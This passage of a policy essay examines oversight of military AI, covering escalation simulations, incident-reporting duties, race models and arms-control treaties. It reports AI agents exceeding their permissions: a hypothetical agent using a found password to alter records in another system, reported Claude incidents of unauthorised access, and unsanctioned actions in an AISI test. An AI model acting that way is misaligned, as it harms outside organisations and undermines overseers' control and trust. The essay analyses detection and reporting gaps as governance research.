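The experiments' designs also encouraged escalation. Payne included random accidents that could only make an action more aggressive. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of these accidents in the 21 games, which caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Touchent made launching the winning move and ruled out retaliation. Jensen and colleagues offered a fixed list of answers, and when they added "None of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation responses. The study also had no human answers for comparison. Most of the models tested are older than the best ones on sale in December 2026.

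The simulations are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would recommend escalation in a real crisis, but better evidence that its advice is unstable. The artificial scenario cannot explain why the same model gives different answers to the same question, or changes its advice with the language. Part of the variation came from a setting that makes models' answers more random, which a military customer could turn down. The model would then answer more consistently, but not necessarily correctly.

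### One failure in three settings

An AI agent reconciling supply records might find that the totals do not match. It could then use a password it found in an old file to enter a second system without permission and change the records there until the totals agree. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four comparable cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

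In the first setting, a European company has developed the model and runs it for a hospital group. If the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, the company must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, adds deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. If the agent exposed patients' data, the hospital group would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The Commission can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it if it refuses.

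Suppose a Californian developer uses the agent in its own offices. If nobody is injured, the developer probably does not have to tell anyone outside. Unauthorised access alone is not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53 unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If the altered records led to a death through loss of control, the developer would have 15 days to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services. If death or serious injury were imminent, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the fault might appear there, but the law does not let the office order a developer to stop using the agent.

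An AI agent might use a valid password to alter ammunition records on a classified American military network. Pentagon rules require units to report network intrusions up the chain of command, in some cases within minutes, but the unit might mistake the changes for a clerical error because the password was valid. If staff recognised the problem, a commander or the network's operators could disconnect the model at once, faster than any regulator could act. No published rule appears to require them to tell the developer or other agencies that use the same model. If the agent was doing intelligence work, the law requires the agency to tell Congress's intelligence committees about a "significant intelligence failure", but the agency initially decides what is significant.

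| | European company | Californian developer's offices | Classified military network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the operator must tell if nobody is injured | The AI Office, if the security breach is serious | Probably nobody outside | Superiors and network security staff, if they class it as an intrusion |
| Whom it must tell if somebody dies | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | The chain of command, and Congress in some cases |
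| How soon | 5 days for a serious breach and 10 for a death, under the code | 15 days for a death, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Internal deadlines only, for most incidents |
| Who can order a halt | The company, or the Commission through a request backed by fines | The company | Commanders, network operators and their superiors |
| Outside body with a right to test the model | The AI Office | None under SB 53 | None |

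### What nobody outside would find out

The most obvious gap is in incident reporting. People who know about a military AI failure can stop it quickly, but they do not have to warn anyone else who uses the model. California's rules have a similar gap for failures that injure nobody, so removing the military exemption from a law like SB 53 would not close the gap for those failures.

A duty to report is also of little use if nobody notices the failure. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company missed it in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the incident only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, so outside evaluation helped before METR had read the files. After finding the incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and notified everyone affected.

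Outside testers also find failures themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with the model's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after the year's incidents. No outside evaluator has a right to look for similar behaviour on a classified network.

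Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap. SB 53 protects employees who manage critical safety risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities, and the EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act. American military and intelligence staff can take classified concerns to an inspector general and, with restrictions, to Congress. But they could face prosecution for giving secret records to a journalist or to an engineer without a clearance at the model's developer, even though that engineer might be best able to explain the fault. Reporting to an inspector general also depends on that official's independence, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025.

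Agencies also need to learn from each other, because a rare fault is hard to recognise from one unit's records. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 uses and ten units each use the model 1,000 times a month. Each unit will see the fault about once every ten months and may dismiss it as a fluke. If the units pool their records, they will see it about once a month. Fujimoto and Benz cite a GAO recommendation that the Pentagon create a way to share lessons from its effort to link the services' command systems. The incident repository in the Senate's draft defence bill could do this for AI if civilian agencies and developers can use at least some of its contents. The government's remedies may be hard to examine, since Tucker (2026) reported in August that the safety measures under discussion were secret (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

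### Military security and discipline

Armed forces have security that many AI companies lack. Anthropic's four incidents happened because a test that was supposed to be offline was connected to the internet by mistake. In AISI's test, the connection was deliberate. A classified network is separate from the public internet, so an agent that exceeded its instructions there would have much more trouble reaching a stranger's computer. The people who use the network have had background checks, and their superiors can order them to stop using a model immediately. An AI company may hesitate to do the same with a model it sells.

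AISI is a civilian body, but its response shows that a government organisation doing sensitive work can be both disciplined and open. It reported its own incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet access, added live monitoring with help from Britain's cybersecurity agency, and resumed most testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

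Military discipline helps most against leaks, theft and disobedience, and less when a model gives a wrong answer and everyone follows the approved procedure. A closed network protects outsiders from an agent that strays beyond its task, but not the people on a target list that the agent helped to write. These advantages are a good reason to run dangerous models on military networks instead of a careless company's, but the armed forces still need a tester who can examine the logs and a duty to warn other units of failures.

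## Whether rivalry between states requires the exemption

A government could accept the case for an outside tester and still refuse to have one because its rivals would not. The argument is that if the United States waits for inspectors and China does not, China will field better systems sooner and the United States will lose by being careful.

Pete Hegseth built the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy on this reasoning. In his memo to the department's senior leaders, he writes that "speed wins" and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" (Department of War, 2026). He later said that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that his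 under secretary, Emil Michael, believes the department has historically used too little AI.

The argument works only if outside checks take long enough to matter, a system fielded without them still gives an advantage, and the rival actually skips them.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precaution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

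A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e*, enmity, measures how bad it is to lose. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

The table applies these rules to two states, A and B, with µ = 1. Neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Each can take full precautions or cut them to 0.8. If only A cuts them, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 percent, but one in five of its wins ends in disaster.

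| Choice | A's average score if losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | A's average score if losing is a quarter as bad (*e* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Only A cuts | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Only B cuts | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Both cut | 0.40 | 0.70 |

In the middle column, A does better by cutting precautions whether or not B does. The same is true of B, so both cut and end up worse off than if neither had. In the right-hand column, a disaster would harm both states and be much worse than losing the race. A then does better with full precautions even if B cuts its own. A would win more often if it cut them too, but the added risk of disaster would outweigh that benefit.

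States may cut precautions below 0.8. A further small cut raises a team's chance of winning, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, but the cut also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, teams take full precautions. For two states with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, precautions fall to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it would be 80 percent. If *e* drops to 0.5, two states take full precautions again. Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) also take full precautions if µ is at least 2, because skill then matters so much that cutting precautions gains little.

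In the model, if both states know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent at *e* = 1, and from zero to about 42 percent at *e* = 0.5, because a leader with a close rival behind it has more reason to cut corners. This weakens the case for transparency about capabilities, but the model doesn't include an inspector who could show each state what precautions the other takes. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome.

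How tempting it is for a state to skip checks on military AI depends largely on who would suffer from an accident. An AI system that misread a warning and helped to start a nuclear war would ruin both sides, as in the right-hand column. A targeting error mostly kills foreign civilians, so it harms the careless state far less than the model assumes, and the temptation to skip checks is stronger than in either column. That helps to explain why states skip them, but hardly justifies it. The model also has a single race with a single winner, whereas armed forces compete over many systems for decades and can copy what works.

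### Whether checks cost the lead

In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) makes the fullest case against the belief that a lead of even a month protects a country better than oversight could. He argues that this belief holds only if the lead lasts, rules seriously slow development, and the gain in security is larger than the new dangers, and he doubts all three.

He has good evidence that leads do not last. In one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. But the ranking covers commercial chatbots, and a military lead also depends on weapons, data and training.

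The evidence on delay is more mixed. The median time that American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and review deadlines. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40 percent. But Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. He also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months. He cites the case to show that China regulates AI too, but six months is longer than some of the leads he calls fleeting. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks.

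Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that complying with rules on frontier models would cost a small fraction of what the models cost to develop, and that only a few companies train such models, once or twice a year. This argument is persuasive on financial grounds, but defence officials worry more about time.

A check of fixed length causes a delay that does not grow over time. If an outside body took 60 days to check each new model, the armed forces would stay 60 days behind a rival that had the same models and no check. The gap would widen only if reviewers fell behind, which is more likely after cuts like those Hegseth made to the Pentagon's testing office.

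Whether an unreliable system gives an advantage depends on its job. An army can use a cheap attack drone that misses one time in three, because it can send another. A warning system that reports one false attack a year may be worse than none. Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* records both the hope that American companies will let the armed forces field frontier AI rapidly and the objection that leading in technology does not automatically bring a military advantage. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This criticism is a little unfair, because the Department of War memo also orders measures of "mission impact", though it sets no target for errors.

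The best reply to Abiri is that armed forces learn by using new tools in the field. Hegseth wants operators to have them early, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". No test range can fully imitate an enemy who is trying to win. If leads last only months, a delay of months could use up the whole lead, which would matter a great deal if a war began in that time. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits. The dangers he describes in most detail, disinformation and help with biological weapons, come largely from models that companies release to the public. His article is therefore a stronger argument for regulating companies than for inspecting armies.

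This reply justifies early use of expendable drones better than early use of targeting software, whose mistakes may look like successes. It also depends on somebody recording the failures. Outside reviewers could do that while a system is in service, without delaying its deployment.

### What is known about China

China's civilian AI rules cover services offered to the public, so they are little guide to what its armed forces do. The People's Liberation Army's use of AI is publicly known only in outline. The government's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentized" forms, meaning ones built around AI. Published procurement notices show the army buying AI for intelligence analysis, maintenance, electronic warfare and uncrewed vehicles. In 2024, researchers with ties to the army described a military assistant they had built on Llama, a model that the American company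 Meta had released for anyone to download.

China says publicly that people should stay in control of weapons. At the UN Security Council in 2023, its ambassador urged states to "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony", as Abiri notes. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can switch off and that evolve by themselves. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

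China appears to have published no equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Its army's internal rules may be weak, or they may be strict, since a ruling party that prizes political control has reason to distrust weapons that act alone. American officials who seek a permanent exemption because they believe China skips the checks are therefore relying on an unproven premise.

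Acting on the guess can also make it true. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of President Trump's June memorandum, predicts that if one country speeds up its military use of AI, this will push others to catch up, because none can see how much human oversight its competitors keep. Hegseth cites China's haste to justify moving quickly, and Chinese officials can cite his memo for the same purpose.

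### Treaties with and without inspectors

If rivalry is the obstacle, states could try to remove it by accepting the same limits, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly this can fail. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and kept to the ban. The Soviet Union signed the convention, but within about two years it had set up Biopreparat and was expanding its secret programme, and it went on violating the ban for some twenty years.

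Kanatjan Alibekov, who helped run the Soviet programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Earlier visits might not have stopped the Soviet leaders, but they would have removed one of the programme's justifications.

The careful side did not lose this race. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons were hard to use in battle. Defenders of exemptions can fairly answer that AI is useful every day of a war. But a state that lets an inspector test its AI still keeps the AI, so it sacrifices much less than a state that gives up a weapon.

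In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and companies' secrets. The first objection had some merit, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, so an inspector has to judge what it is for. The same problem is worse for software, since someone can copy or retrain a model in an afternoon.

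Nuclear arms control went better for a time because inspectors had something to measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, which ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, nearly six years after its inspections stopped.

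Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Experts from opposing states can agree on a radiation reading, but research into the inner workings of models has produced nothing they would all accept as proof that a model is safe. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

Belfield proposes measuring the chips instead. Each step in making advanced AI chips depends on very few companies, often one to three, whereas comparable nuclear goods have six to 59 makers. States could register every advanced chip and audit large data centres. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use without learning what it was computing. An international agency would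 certify each country's rules, and uncertified countries could not import the chips.

This could plausibly reveal a secret attempt to train a very large model. It would not reveal whether an army had put an existing model into its targeting software, and the small models that steer drones need too little computing power to stand out. Belfield recognises that the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need huge concentrations of chips. The nuclear system he bases it on also has a military exemption. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their military sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. An AI agency designed the same way could leave the most important military programmes uninspected.

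### Talks on military AI

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed the subject for more than ten years. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

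The convention's review conference in November did not go that far. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an "international instrument", and that states postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia alone. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". That description is generous, though a finished text would at least force opponents to object to specific terms.

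Campaigners counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules, and 163 supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in October (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Such resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty without the main military powers would not limit the race among them.

The Geneva draft is also narrow, covering systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, as ThePrint reported in March. A program like Maven, which recommends targets to an officer, falls outside that description. Other efforts have a wider scope but commit states to less. The broadest are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña.

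| Effort | Standing | Frontier models used outside weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts' draft | Under negotiation until 2028 | Not covered |
| REAIM summits, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Voluntary. At the 2026 summit 35 of 85 countries signed, without the United States or China. | Covered in general terms |
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Voluntary. Nearly 60 states joined, without China or Russia. | Covered, including decision support |
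| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political statement by two leaders | Not covered. It says only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. |
| UN committee's draft on AI governance, November 2026 | Approved in committee, not binding | Civilian uses only |

The UN draft in the last row leaves out military AI, as national laws do. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft, which passed by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. Military uses are left to the experts in Geneva, who discuss weapons. A frontier model that summarises intelligence or drafts a president's options is therefore covered at most by the voluntary texts, none of which lets an outsider check it. The Biden-Xi statement would allow a model to write the assessment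 that persuades a leader to launch nuclear weapons.

States could start with the confidence-building measures that Fujimoto and Benz point to, which need no inspectors and reduce risk through openness without limiting any weapon. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Fudan University notes that military AI has no stable channel of this kind. A similar agreement could require a state to warn its rival when a military AI system malfunctions in a way that might look like an attack. It would not slow either side's deployment, and both would have good reason to use it, because an honest warning could stop the other from shooting back.
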